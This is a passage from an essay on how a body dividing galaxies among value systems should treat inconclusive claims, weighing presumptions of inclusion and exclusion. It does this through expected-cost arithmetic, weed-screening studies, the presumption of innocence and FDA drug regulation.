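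It might also deter people from becoming cruel, though this is less certain. Kaplow's wrongdoers weigh a private benefit against an expected penalty, and some would-be tyrants might do the same. But the members of the sect think tormenting heretics is right, so a penalty is more likely to make them hide their aims than give them up.

### Claimants who cannot argue

Some beings cannot meet a burden of proof. A small child cannot explain her ultimate aims and probably has no settled ones. An isolated people that has refused contact does not know that anyone is dividing up galaxies. Beings who do not yet exist cannot send a representative. Their silence does not suggest that they are hiding something, so the reasoning behind information-forcing defaults does not apply to them. A presumption of exclusion would still treat them the same as a sect that refuses to answer questions.

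Value systems cannot seek a share of the long-term future themselves, but advocates could seek one for them. Advocates could also take on the burden of proof, though how much they could prove varies a great deal.

An advocate for a child can't show what she will want at forty, but he can offer the base rate as evidence, since most children grow up without wanting to torture anyone. Courts already let children own property through trustees without making the children prove that they will use it well. But a trustee who held a galaxy for a child might also shape her aims, so the body would have to examine the trustee too.

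Collecting evidence about an isolated people could itself wrong them. An assessor could learn about their aims only by making the contact they have refused, which might expose them to disease and would certainly change them. Their advocate would have to rely on what outsiders had already seen and on how similar societies behave. That evidence might show that they are probably benign but still fall short of a 95 per cent standard.

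Claims for beings who do not yet exist are the hardest to prove, because those beings' aims may depend on whoever creates them. A claimant could ask for a galaxy on behalf of a trillion gentle minds it promises to create, then create something else or keep the galaxy for itself. If the body gave separate shares to future beings, the sect might volunteer as their advocate. Even an honest advocate could prove very little about what such beings will want, so most of the evidence would have to be about the people who intend to make them.

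## How each default changes the errors

The two defaults give different results only in inconclusive cases, so how much better or worse one is than the other depends on which value systems those cases involve.

### A thousand claimants

Suppose 1,000 claimants apply for galaxies. Fifty of them are abhorrent, but the body dividing the galaxies doesn't know which. Its investigators correctly identify half of the abhorrent claimants, reach no conclusion about 45 per cent and wrongly clear 5 per cent. They clear half of the benign claimants, reach no conclusion about 48 per cent and wrongly condemn 2 per cent.

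| | Found abhorrent | Inconclusive | Found benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abhorrent** | 25 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| **Benign** | 19 | 456 | 475 | 950 |

The fractional counts are averages over many such rounds. Under either default, the 2.5 abhorrent claimants that fooled the investigators get galaxies and the 19 benign ones they condemned do not. Only better investigation or a different standard of proof could change that. The default determines the outcome for the 478.5 claimants in the middle column.

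| | Wrongful inclusions | Wrongful exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| **Presumption of inclusion** | 25 | 19 |
| **Presumption of exclusion** | 2.5 | 475 |

Switching the default from inclusion to exclusion prevents 22.5 wrongful inclusions but causes 456 wrongful exclusions, so about 20 benign claimants lose their galaxies for every abhorrent claimant kept out.

A presumption of inclusion leads to 44 errors and a presumption of exclusion to 477.5, so inclusion would be the better default if the two kinds of error were equally bad. But hardly anyone thinks that giving a galaxy to torturers is only as bad as denying one to a harmless sect. The next table shows the total harm from each default under several assumptions about how bad a wrongful inclusion is, counting each wrongful exclusion as one unit of harm.

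| Cost ratio | Cost of presuming inclusion | Cost of presuming exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 477.5 |
| 10 | 269 | 500 |
| 20 | 519 | 525 |
| 30 | 769 | 550 |
| 100 | 2,519 | 725 |

The two defaults are equally bad if a wrongful inclusion is about 20.3 times as bad as a wrongful exclusion (456 divided by 22.5). Someone who thinks it is only ten times as bad should therefore presume inclusion here, even though this lets in ten times as many abhorrent claimants.

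### The threshold

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single claimant. Let *p* be the probability that it is abhorrent and *k* the cost ratio. Including it risks a loss of *k* with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *pk*. Excluding it risks a loss of 1 with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is 1 − *p*. Exclusion is better when *pk* is greater than 1 − *p*, which rearranges to

*p* > 1/(1 + *k*).

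With a cost ratio of 1, the body should exclude a claimant that is more likely than not to be abhorrent. The threshold falls to 20 per cent with a ratio of 4, 5 per cent with a ratio of 19, and 1 per cent with a ratio of 99. The newly formed group with its patterns of light had a 25 per cent chance of being abhorrent after the inspector's report, so it should lose its galaxy if the cost ratio is above 3. If an assessor can say only that the chance is between 10 and 70 per cent, the group should still lose its galaxy whenever the ratio is above 9, because even 10 per cent then exceeds the threshold.

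The rule also explains the result for the thousand claimants. Of the 478.5 inconclusive cases, 22.5 (4.7 per cent) are abhorrent. That percentage is the threshold for a cost ratio of about 20.3.

John Kaplan, an American law professor, brought this kind of reasoning into the theory of legal proof in 1968. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes on his article, *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, he argued that a verdict should reflect a calculation of expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. *Mathematical Model for Jury Decisions* (2011) describes the version that Kaplan and Alan Cullison proposed for jurors. In that version, a juror who thinks the defendant is 75 or 90 per cent likely to be guilty still can't vote until he has measured how repugnant he finds each kind of mistake.

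The course notes mention the natural objection that a juror should try to get at the truth, not maximise utility. But a body that must either grant or refuse a galaxy, and wants only to be right as often as possible, is in effect treating the two errors as equally bad. That is a strong commitment, though it doesn't look like one, and it would lead the body to give the new group its galaxy despite a one in four chance of atrocities.

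In *Trial by Mathematics*, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe objects more broadly that mathematical methods would conflict too badly with other important values for courts to use them generally, even if they made trials much more accurate. His objection covers the design of trial procedures as well as the conduct of particular trials, so it would apply to the choice of a default too. It has some force if benign claimants have a right to a share, since someone who believes in such a right may not accept that wronging 456 of them can be weighed against anything else. But even if the body refuses to do the arithmetic, it will still adopt one of the defaults, and its choice will still produce one of the two sets of errors.

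### Changing the numbers

The break-even ratio is very sensitive to the base rate. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 claimants are abhorrent and the investigators are as accurate as before. The inconclusive cases then include 135 abhorrent claimants and 336 benign ones, so switching to exclusion is better if wrongly including an abhorrent claimant is more than about 2.5 times as bad as wrongly excluding a benign one. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

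| Abhorrent claimants per 1,000 | Wrongful inclusions prevented by the switch | Wrongful exclusions caused by it | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 475.2 | about 106 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 456 | about 20 |
| 300 | 135 | 336 | about 2.5 |
| 500 | 225 | 240 | about 1.1 |

Two people can therefore agree about how bad the errors are and how good the investigators are, yet favour opposite defaults. If both consider one kind of error 10 times as bad as the other, the one who expects 50 abhorrent claimants should presume inclusion and the one who expects 300 should presume exclusion.

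Finding out which of them is right is worthwhile only if the answer could change the decision. If they had put the ratio at 100, both would presume exclusion, and research into the base rate would not affect the choice of default. Ecologists who screen plants and animals have a similar problem. In *A benefit analysis of screening for invasive species*, Sahlin, Rydén and colleagues use value-of-information analysis to work out which uncertainties are most worth reducing before anyone pays to reduce them.

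If better investigation resolves the same share of abhorrent and benign cases, the choice of default matters less, but the better default stays the same. Suppose the investigators return to the original thousand and correctly resolve half of the inconclusive cases of each kind. That leaves 11.25 abhorrent claimants and 228 benign ones unresolved. Switching to exclusion would now prevent 11.25 wrongful inclusions and cause 228 wrongful exclusions. Both numbers are half what they were, so the break-even ratio is still about 20.

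The ratio does change if one kind of claimant becomes easier to resolve than the other. Abhorrent claimants have good reason to hide their aims, and they might get better at it. If investigators exposed only 5 per cent of them instead of 50 per cent, and those no longer exposed went into the inconclusive group, that group would contain 45 abhorrent claimants. The break-even ratio would fall to about 10.

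The default could also affect the evidence, as the law of penalty defaults suggests. Suppose a presumption of exclusion led half of the 456 undecided benign claimants to prove themselves benign, and none of the abhorrent ones could. That presumption would then cause 228 more wrongful exclusions than a presumption of inclusion, and the break-even ratio would again be about 10. But if half of the undecided abhorrent claimants faked the same proof, the ratio would return to about 20.

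### Weeds

Nobody has yet screened value systems for a share of the long-term future, but quarantine services have spent decades on a problem with the same structure. Gardeners and farmers want to import new plants. Most are harmless, but a few spread out of control and do great damage. Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, reports that 67 per cent of the foreign plant species now growing wild in Australia were deliberately imported, either as ornaments or for agriculture.

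Australia's Weed Risk Assessment scores a plant using 49 questions. Australia allows in plants with low scores, keeps out those with high scores, and requires further investigation of those in between, which correspond to the inconclusive cases. Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues (2008), in *Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies*, compared tests of the system in places as different as Florida, Hawaii and the Czech Republic. On average, the system correctly identified 90 per cent of major invaders and 70 per cent of harmless plants.

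*When to ignore advice* (Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune, 1999) had already pointed out a problem with figures like these. Few imported species become pests, so even an accurate test may produce far more false alarms than correct warnings. Suppose that 2 per cent of the plants proposed for import would become weeds, that the test spots them as well as it spots major invaders, and that a quarantine service refuses every plant the test doesn't accept. Out of 1,000 plants, it would stop at least 18 of the 20 weeds but also refuse 294 of the 980 harmless plants, or about 16 harmless plants for each weed stopped. Restating the argument, Lonsdale says that whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of letting in a pest relative to the cost of losing a useful organism.

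The base rate for plants is also poorly known, with estimates ranging from 0.01 per cent to 17 per cent. With the accuracy figures above, the lowest estimate means losing more than 3,000 harmless plants for each weed stopped, and the highest means losing fewer than two. Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung confirmed statistically that the probability that a plant with a given score is a weed depends heavily on the base rate. They had to correct for the high proportion of weeds among the plants used to develop the system, which was much higher than a quarantine service would normally see.

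*Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits* (Keller, Lodge and Finnoff, 2006) argues that screening pays even though it will exclude many harmless species for every invader it stops. The model compares the profits lost on harmless plants with the damage avoided, over periods of 10 to 500 years. The long periods matter because people rarely eradicate an established invasive species, so the damage continues. Keller and colleagues found that Australia's screening programme had a positive net benefit under every reasonable set of assumptions they tried, even though they deliberately used low estimates of the damage and high estimates of the value of ornamental plants.

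The figures behind the study allow a rough estimate of the cost ratio. According to IATP, an American policy institute, people have introduced 25,360 foreign plant species to Australia, of which 1,366, or about 5 per cent, have become invasive. Ornamental plants that became invasive do over $2 billion of damage a year. The market for imported ornamental plants is about $2.5 billion, according to Land Letter (2006), an environmental news weekly. If ornamentals make up the same proportion of harmless species as of invasive ones, an average invader does about 14 times as much damage in a year as an average harmless plant earns in sales. With a base rate of 5 per cent and the accuracy figures from Gordon and colleagues, screening would refuse only about six harmless plants per weed, so the damage avoided would comfortably exceed the sales lost. With a base rate of 2 per cent it would refuse about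 16, and on these crude numbers the sales lost would slightly exceed the damage avoided. The disagreement between the two papers is therefore smaller than it looks, because much of it is about which base rate to use.

Keller, Lodge and colleagues reported in a conference abstract that screening Australia's ornamental imports pays once the test is right more than about 70 per cent of the time. A later model, described in the University of Georgia's *Screening horticultural imports*, applies something close to the threshold rule to each plant. It compares the plant's probability of becoming a weed with the average cost of a new weed and the sales lost by refusing a safe plant. Its designers estimate a net benefit of at least $80,000 to $140,000 per species assessed.

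*Weed risk assessment* is more sceptical, and doubts that even refined tests will predict much better than whether a plant has been invasive elsewhere and how well the climate suits it. It considers spending more on finding and managing weeds early instead, which is sensible if people can find them in time. But *Risk Analysis and Bioeconomics of Invasive Species to Inform Policy and Management*, a research review by Lodge, Simonin and colleagues (2016), concludes that prevention generally has the greatest long-term net benefit, since harm is harder and more expensive to reduce at later stages of an invasion. Removing an owner who has had a million years to fortify a galaxy would presumably be harder than removing weeds from a garden.

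Lonsdale also lists ways that tests can make screening systems look better than they are, and several would apply to claimants. Researchers may drop a species from a test because they don't have enough information about it, which removes the cases that a default has to decide. They may describe a plant as it grows in its new country, where it has escaped its old pests and diseases and often looks very different, although a real assessor would have to judge it from its behaviour at home. Similarly, claimants' records show only how they behaved among neighbours and rivals. Some plants also become invasive only hundreds of years after they arrive, so admitting a species that seems harmless today may turn out to have been a mistake.

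Weed screening provides some evidence about how many cases a default might have to decide. Gordon (2008), in *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment*, applied the system to 100 species that importers had brought into the United States since 1995. It accepted more than 70, rejected fewer than 10 and left 20 for further evaluation. In the earlier tests, a second round of questions had cut the proportion needing further evaluation from 27 to 10 per cent. A small extra check can therefore sometimes resolve most of the inconclusive cases, though botanists know far more about plants than anyone knows about the aims of rewritten minds.

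Wrongly excluding a value system also differs morally from wrongly excluding a plant. A plant loses nothing when a quarantine officer turns it away, and the gardener who wanted it can buy another kind. When a body wrongly excludes a claimant, the loss falls on the claimant and on any beings who would have lived well in its share of the future. Estimates of lost sales omit these losses, so the economic benefits of strict plant screening give little reason to expect that strict screening of value systems would be worthwhile.

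### How many claimants would be abhorrent

Botanists can count how many past plant introductions went wrong, but no such record exists for people who control galaxies. Any estimate of the base rate therefore has to come from arguments about what people would want if they had enormous power and a very long time to think.

Lodge and colleagues calculate the probability that a species does harm by multiplying the probabilities that it arrives, establishes itself, spreads and has an impact. A similar calculation for claimants would multiply the probabilities that their present aims call for something abhorrent, that those aims survive long reflection, and that the holders act on them. If these were 20, 25 and 60 per cent, the result would be 3 per cent. One would then have to add the chance that a claimant starts with decent aims and reasons their way to terrible ones. Most of the disagreement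 is about whether aims would survive reflection and how many people would change for the worse.

Optimists think that most cruelty is a means to something else. A dictator terrorises people because he would lose power if he stopped, and he would have no need to if he had a galaxy to himself and no rivals. Optimists also suspect that people exaggerate how evil their enemies are. Every country at war calls the other side's leader a monster, but it is hard to believe that all these leaders are monsters, since rising to power probably selects for competence much more than for cruelty. Someone who really hated a particular enemy might torment that person for ever, which would be dreadful, but would have little reason to create trillions of copies of him to torment too. Someone who was indifferent to a certain kind of being would have no reason to create any.

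Pessimists reply that means can turn into ends. A person who has been ruthless for decades may come to value ruthlessness for itself, and would then defend it against any argument for giving it up. Some people also enjoy hurting others, including some who have gone to great lengths to hurt children, and it isn't obvious that knowing more facts would make such people kinder. The optimists' point about dictators also doesn't apply to Cederborg's sect, which treats the suffering of heretics as an end in itself.

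The pessimists' best argument is that an owner who is merely indifferent to some kinds of being, rather than sadistic, might still make them suffer as a by-product of getting what he wants, such as meat, useful minds that happen to suffer as they work, or a wild landscape with real predators and parasites. In farming, people plainly do create beings they care nothing about. Optimists can answer that an owner this rich would need only a trace of concern to choose a painless method. That is persuasive where painless methods are nearly as good by the owner's own standards, but not where the suffering is part of what he wants, as it may be for someone who values authentic wilderness.

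So sadists are probably rare, but owners who would allow terrible things through indifference could be fairly common. More precise estimates are hard to make, partly because nobody has said exactly what long reflection involves. The same person might turn out quite differently after ten thousand years of conversation among philosophers than if a machine extrapolated his wishes, and either process might go wrong and leave him with aims nobody would recognise as his.

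The base rate also depends on how grave a wrong must be to make a value system abhorrent. Some people think that no amount of happiness could make up for the endless torture of a few thousand victims, while others would accept a future containing it if nearly everything else went well. Anyone who thinks any severe suffering is disqualifying may find almost every human claimant abhorrent, including those who only want to keep some wilderness. A lower threshold for abhorrence raises the base rate, but it also lowers the average cost ratio, because the additional wrongful inclusions are milder than a galaxy of torture chambers. Someone who counts the wilderness lovers as abhorrent therefore needs a lower cost ratio than one chosen with the sect in mind.

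Suppose an optimist expects 1 per cent of claimants to be abhorrent and a pessimist expects 30 per cent. With the investigators from the invented example, their break-even ratios are about 106 and 2.5. Both should presume inclusion if they think a wrongful inclusion is twice as bad as a wrongful exclusion, and exclusion if they think it is a thousand times as bad. For any ratio between 2.5 and 106, their different estimates of how many claimants are abhorrent will lead them to favour different defaults.

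## Why criminal law presumes innocence, and which reasons carry over

People who cannot agree on how many claimants are abhorrent might look to criminal law, which has long had a default for doubtful cases. The accused goes free unless the prosecution proves guilt, and a presumption of inclusion would treat claimants the same way. Whether criminal law is a good model depends on why it has this rule.

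In *Coffin v. United States* (1895), Francis and Percival Coffin were accused of helping the president of an Indianapolis bank misuse its money. The trial judge told the jurors to acquit if they had a reasonable doubt, but refused to add that the law presumed the Coffins innocent. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the judge was wrong to refuse, and called the presumption "axiomatic and elementary".

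English law settled the point later, in the House of Lords' decision in *Woolmington v. DPP* (1935). The defendant had killed his estranged wife with a gun. He said that he had brought it to threaten suicide and that it went off by accident. The trial judge told the jury that once the prosecution had proved the killing, the defendant had to satisfy them that it was an accident. The Lords quashed the conviction. Viscount Sankey called the prosecution's duty to prove guilt a "golden thread" in English criminal law, with exceptions for insanity and for cases where a statute says otherwise.

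The trial judge's instruction was based on a 1762 textbook. Under that approach, an accused killer had to clear himself, yet until 1898 the law did not let him testify. Law & Liberty's *The Fragile Presumption of Innocence* describes classical Athens as a society that largely presumed guilt.

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that the Constitution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for children charged with crimes as well as for adults. A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook, while admitting that the evidence might leave a reasonable doubt. State law required only that the theft be more likely than not, and the boy faced up to six years in a training school.

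Judges and philosophers have given several reasons for presuming innocence, and some apply much better than others to a group that wants a galaxy.

### Which mistake is worse

The most familiar reason is that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The U.S. Supreme Court in *Coffin* collected other versions, including Sir Matthew Hale's, which used five guilty people, and Sir John Fortescue's, which used twenty. If a wrongful conviction is at least ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold rule implies that a court should convict only when guilt is at least 91 per cent likely. Hale's ratio gives 83 per cent and Fortescue's gives 95.

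In his concurrence in *Winship*, Justice Harlan argued that the standard of proof should reflect how bad each kind of error is. In a lawsuit over money, a mistake in favour of either side is generally equally bad, so a claim only has to be more likely than not. In a criminal trial, Harlan thought a wrongful conviction was far worse than a wrongful acquittal.

Harlan's method can also be applied to deciding who gets a galaxy, but it gives a different answer there. A body dividing galaxies could adopt Blackstone's ratio only if it believed that denying a galaxy to a harmless group was ten times as bad as giving one to torturers. Hardly anyone believes this. A wrongly acquitted thief returns to a town with locks, neighbours and police, which limit the harm he can do. There may be no such limit for a sect with a galaxy to itself. Taken alone, this reason favours a presumption of exclusion, although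 a low enough base rate of harmful groups could outweigh it.

### The victims of wrongful acquittals

Even in criminal law, Blackstone's comparison may leave people out. Dyer (2025), in *The Golden Thread of Woolmington*, points out that people who know the case for its golden thread often overlook that it arose from domestic violence. She assesses the facts using a police form for judging the risk to victims, and finds numerous warning signs in Woolmington's behaviour towards his 17-year-old wife, Violet.

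Laudan makes the general objection in *The Rules of Trial, Political Morality, and the Costs of Error* (2011). Wrongful acquittals also have victims, the people whom the acquitted go on to attack, and they have to be counted when comparing wrongful acquittals with wrongful convictions. If ten wrongly acquitted robbers each go on to commit two serious assaults, the comparison is between one innocent person in prison and twenty people assaulted, and Blackstone's preference is no longer obvious. Laudan suspects that the high standard of proof in criminal trials does more harm than good.

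Defenders of the standard can reply, with good reason, that a wrongful conviction usually leaves a criminal at large as well. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* examines 15 Dutch cases of people who were convicted and later exonerated. In 12 of them, somebody else had committed the crime. If an innocent man is in prison for a robbery, the real robber is probably still free, so the harm to his future victims counts against wrongful convictions as well as wrongful acquittals. Defenders can also say that a state is more responsible for locking up an innocent person than for a crime it fails to prevent, and that the police can still arrest an acquitted robber for his next robbery.

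These replies are much weaker for galaxies. Turning away a harmless group does not let an abhorrent one take the galaxy, unless the body gives it to the next applicant without checking. If the body gives the sect a galaxy, it also supplies the means for a crime rather than just failing to prevent one, and there may be nobody able to arrest the sect afterwards. Laudan's objection is controversial when applied to criminal trials, but it is hard to reject when applied to anyone who would choose a default for galaxies by counting only the claimants turned away.

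The presumption of innocence also fails to protect some innocent people. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, estimated that at least 4.1 per cent of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent. Only 1.6 per cent of those sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004 were later exonerated (117 of 7,482). But exonerations undercount the innocent, because lawyers and courts examine a case most closely while the prisoner faces execution, and many prisoners leave death row for a life sentence, after which few people keep investigating.

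Gross and colleagues handled this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early. They treated prisoners no longer under threat of execution as having left the study, and estimated how many would have been exonerated within 21 years if everyone had stayed under threat. They consider the estimate conservative because some innocent prisoners would never clear their names. According to *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse*, American appeals courts generally consider only procedural errors, and exonerations usually depend on something exceptional, such as compelling new evidence.

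A presumption of inclusion would similarly leave some harmless groups without galaxies. To find out how many, the body would have to keep investigating groups it had already turned away, and it would have little incentive to do so.

### A powerful accuser

The state has police, laboratories and plenty of money, while the accused may have one overworked lawyer. The Coffins' lawyers said they needed to examine more than 2,000 entries in the bank's books, which government officers held and would not let them see. Innocent people can do badly against the state even when officials behave properly. In the Dutch cases, 7 of the 15 people had falsely confessed, though official misconduct did not appear as a cause in any case.

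Corrupt officials can use the courts against their enemies. *Coffin* retells a story about the Roman emperor Julian trying a governor on weak evidence. When the frustrated accuser asked what would become of the guilty if it was enough to deny a charge, Julian asked what would become of the innocent if it was enough to make one.

This reason carries over fairly well. A body that could grant or refuse galaxies would be more powerful than any government in history, and its members might want those galaxies for themselves or their friends. If the new group had to prove itself benign, a hostile official could keep it out by remaining unconvinced. Under a presumption of inclusion, the official would have to make a case against the group, and other people could examine that case.

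But the balance of power might not last. A defendant remains weaker than the state whatever the verdict, whereas a group that is given a galaxy might become stronger than the body that gave it. The body could also abuse its power by admitting an abhorrent ally, and a presumption of inclusion would make this easier, because its members would only have to avoid looking very hard for evidence against the ally.

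### Innocence is hard to prove

If the law made people prove their innocence, some innocent people would go to prison only because they had no witness. A man who was at home alone on the night of a burglary, for example, has no one to confirm where he was. In Woolmington's case, the only other person in the room was dead.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Speiser v. Randall* (1958) applied this concern outside the criminal trial. California gave veterans a property-tax exemption if they swore that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force. A tax assessor could reject the oath and leave the veteran to prove in court that it was true. Two veterans refused to swear, and the Court ruled in their favour. Justice Brennan doubted that anyone could prove such a negative. He also thought that people who had to prove their speech lawful would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" and avoid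 saying things they had a right to say.

Claimants to galaxies would find this even harder, because a criminal charge concerns one act at one time and place. But the difficulty is a good reason to put the burden on the other side only if that side can manage it better. A prosecutor can look for fingerprints, but an objector who has to predict what the new group would do in a thousand years has nothing comparable, and the group knows far more than he does about its own machines. Criminal courts make some allowance for this. An earlier decision that Brennan quotes lets the state make a defendant produce evidence on a point he is better placed to know about, as long as this is not oppressive. The prosecution still has to persuade the jury, just as objectors would still have to persuade the body after the new group had described its machines.

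### Trust between equals

Some philosophers think the presumption of innocence reflects how people ought to treat one another, whatever its effect on the number of mistakes. Duff (2013), in *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?*, bases it on the trust that citizens owe each other and that the state owes its citizens. In *Presumptions Broad and Narrow*, a reply to his critics, he accepts that there are strong arguments for confining the legal presumption to the criminal process, but thinks there are moral presumptions of innocence outside it.

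Hamish Stewart argues in *The Right to be Presumed Innocent* (2014) that everyone has this right simply because they are a person. People have a right not to be punished unless they have done something criminally wrong. Since people will always disagree about whether someone has, a legal system needs a process for settling these disagreements, and the right not to be punished would be worth little if the state could treat the accused as guilty during that process.

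These arguments apply most clearly to the total utilitarians, who may have been citizens of the same society as everyone else for centuries. They apply less clearly to the new group, whose members may share no institutions with the people judging them, so it is doubtful that civic trust extends to them. Stewart's argument avoids this problem if the group's members are persons, but it is about punishment, and refusing someone a galaxy may not be a punishment.

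Trusting someone also doesn't require trusting him with anything he asks for. I can trust my neighbour not to burgle my house without thinking that he should have a nuclear weapon. Duff allows that the roles people take on can limit the trust they are owed without cancelling it. For example, a school that checks the criminal records of everyone who applies to teach does not insult the applicants. Asking for a galaxy is presumably a demanding role of this kind. Trust between equals is therefore a reason to treat claimants with respect and not to assume the worst about them, but it does not show that they should get a share without being asked any questions.

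### Most people are innocent

The American legal scholar Simon Greenleaf, whom *Coffin* quotes, gave a simpler reason. Most people do not break the criminal law, so the law presumes that each person has not. Prakken and Sartor observe that this generalization, though true of people in general, is not true of defendants.

The Court in *Coffin* went further and called the presumption evidence in the defendant's favour. *Putting the 'presumption' back in the 'presumption of innocence'* (2022) instead treats it as a practical presumption, so the rule could still be justified even if Greenleaf's generalisation were false.

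Greenleaf's reason may work better for allocating galaxies than for trials, because no prosecutor has picked out the new group based on evidence against it. If most groups are benign, that is some reason to expect this one to be benign too. But groups that apply for galaxies may not be typical, since people with enormous ambitions are more likely to want one.

### A past act and a future use

Harlan's account of proof concerns disputes over "some earlier event". The boy either took the $112 or did not, and nothing anyone does later can change that. But the question about a claimant is what it would do if it had a share, and that may not yet have a definite answer. For example, some members of the sect might change their minds on the journey.

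This seems to be a reason for leniency, because it is unfair to blame people for a wrong they have not committed. If Stewart is right that punishment requires an actual wrong, no evidence about the future could justify punishing the sect. But port officials who quarantine a traveller who may be infectious are trying to protect other people, not to punish her, and they can do this without blaming her. A body that keeps the sect out could have the same aim.

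The difference also affects how much proof is reasonable to demand. Trials can use witnesses and physical traces because the event has already happened. If objectors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt what a new group would do over the next million years, they would almost never succeed. So if we adopted criminal law's standard of proof along with its burden of proof, we would admit nearly every group that did not openly state its plans to do harm.

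The comparison with trials supports a presumption of exclusion in one respect. In *Winship*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the stigma of a conviction as one reason for requiring strong proof. Under a presumption of inclusion, the body can refuse the new group a galaxy only by declaring it abhorrent. Under a presumption of exclusion, it need only say that the group has not yet shown itself to be benign, so it would condemn fewer groups even though it would turn more away.

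### Taking away or holding back

Acquittal gives a defendant back the freedom he had before his arrest, but a group granted a share of the long-term future gains something new, such as a galaxy. If exclusion only withholds that benefit, an excluded group is no worse off than before it made its claim, and it is hard to see why it should have the same protection as someone facing prison.

However, nobody made the galaxies, and there is a long tradition of thinking that everyone already has some claim to what nobody made. John Locke thought that God gave the earth to people in common, and that anyone could acquire a part of it by working on it if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Left-libertarians such as Hillel Steiner hold that each person has a right to an equal share of the value of natural resources. If Steiner is right, a body that refuses the new group a share is taking what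 already belongs to the group, and should normally have to justify doing so.

A weaker view leads to a similar result. Suppose nobody has a right to a share, but everyone is free to use what nobody owns. The new group could then fly to an empty galaxy and set up its mirrors without asking. To exclude the group, the body would have to stop it by force, which needs a justification that declining to give a present does not. Exclusion merely withholds a benefit if the body already owns the galaxies, or if everyone owns them jointly and nobody may take one without the others' consent. So whether exclusion takes something away depends on which theory of property is true, even though the group had no galaxy before.

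Even if exclusion is a taking, it supports a weaker presumption than criminal law's. A convicted defendant can lose his liberty, but an excluded group usually keeps its home and freedom and loses a fortune. That is closer to a lawsuit over money, where Harlan thought a claim need only be more likely true than not. A group with nowhere else to live would have a stronger case. Its position might resemble that of someone facing deportation, which American law allows only on "clear, unequivocal, and convincing" evidence, a standard between the civil and criminal ones. A right to natural resources also doesn't include a right over whoever lives among them, so the sect's equal share of the universe would not give it a right over any heretics living there.

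*Speiser* suggests that the difference between taking and withholding matters less than what the thing can be used for. California's tax authorities argued that the exemption was a "privilege" or "bounty", so refusing it did not restrict anyone's speech. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that refusing it because of what someone said would deter speech just as a fine would. But the Court distinguished earlier cases in which it had upheld loyalty oaths for public employees, candidates for office and union officials, because those people could endanger the public by misusing their positions. A tax exemption gives a veteran no such power. A galaxy gives its owner far more power than any public office does, so it belongs with the cases where the Court allowed more caution.

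The caution in those cases was limited, though. Anyone who signed the oath could keep the job without having to prove that they had sworn truthfully. To dismiss schoolteachers on security grounds, New York officials had to prove their case at a hearing, on the balance of probabilities. The presumption therefore favoured the teacher, but the standard of proof was much lower than in a criminal trial.

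## Why drug and chemical law puts the burden on the applicant

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first show that it is safe and works. If the evidence leaves the matter open, the medicine stays off the market. The company therefore bears the burden of proof, unlike a criminal defendant. This is probably the best-known presumption of exclusion in any legal system. Lawmakers adopted it in stages, and chemical law has adopted it only in part.

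### From silence to approval

After a poisonous liquid medicine killed about 100 Americans in 1937, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. According to *Promoting Safe and Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, a history by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the act required manufacturers for the first time to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. But an application was approved automatically if the FDA did not act on it within 60 days, a limit officials could extend to at most 180.

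The 1938 Act therefore required the manufacturer to produce the evidence but allowed the drug to be sold if the regulator did not object. This matters when officials are busy, and *Part III* of the FDA's history reports 13,000 applications by 1962, an average of more than ten a week.

In 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings into complaints that companies were charging high prices for new drugs that barely worked. A former medical director of a drug company told him that the trouble with the industry's failures was that "they market so many" of them. Kefauver's bill might have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers had taken it. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) notes that the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law. However, the manufacturer had given it to some doctors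 to test on patients with little supervision. The scandal was therefore a stronger argument for controlling experiments on patients than for changing who had to prove what before a drug could be sold.

The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* barred anyone from selling a new drug until officials approved it, however long they took. Officials had to refuse approval if tests showed that the drug was unsafe, but also if the tests "do not show" that it was safe, or if there was no "substantial evidence" that it would do what its maker claimed. Congress defined substantial evidence as adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works, a demanding standard that still falls well short of certainty.

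The burden stays on the manufacturer after approval. Officials must withdraw a drug if, given new evidence, it is no longer shown to be safe, even if nobody has shown it to be dangerous. Congress also had the FDA review drugs approved since 1938 to see whether they worked. A charter for galaxies modelled on this law would make the newly formed group prove that it was benign before it set up its mirrors, and prove it again whenever new evidence cast doubt on the earlier proof.

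The rule still holds in 2026, although methods for weighing evidence are changing. The FDA has issued draft guidance on Bayesian clinical trials, which combine new results with a prior estimate. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the decision to treat that prior as information from before the study rather than as subjective belief. A favourable prior does not shift the burden of proof, so a manufacturer that has one can still fail to meet that burden.

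### Chemicals that were already there

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, by contrast, existing chemicals stayed on the market by default. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict one only if it had a reasonable basis to conclude that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk", and it then had to choose the least burdensome restriction that would give adequate protection. The agency also generally needed some sign of danger or heavy exposure before it could even order a company to run tests. Rothschild (2024) reports in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review* that the vast majority of chemicals have never been tested for safety.

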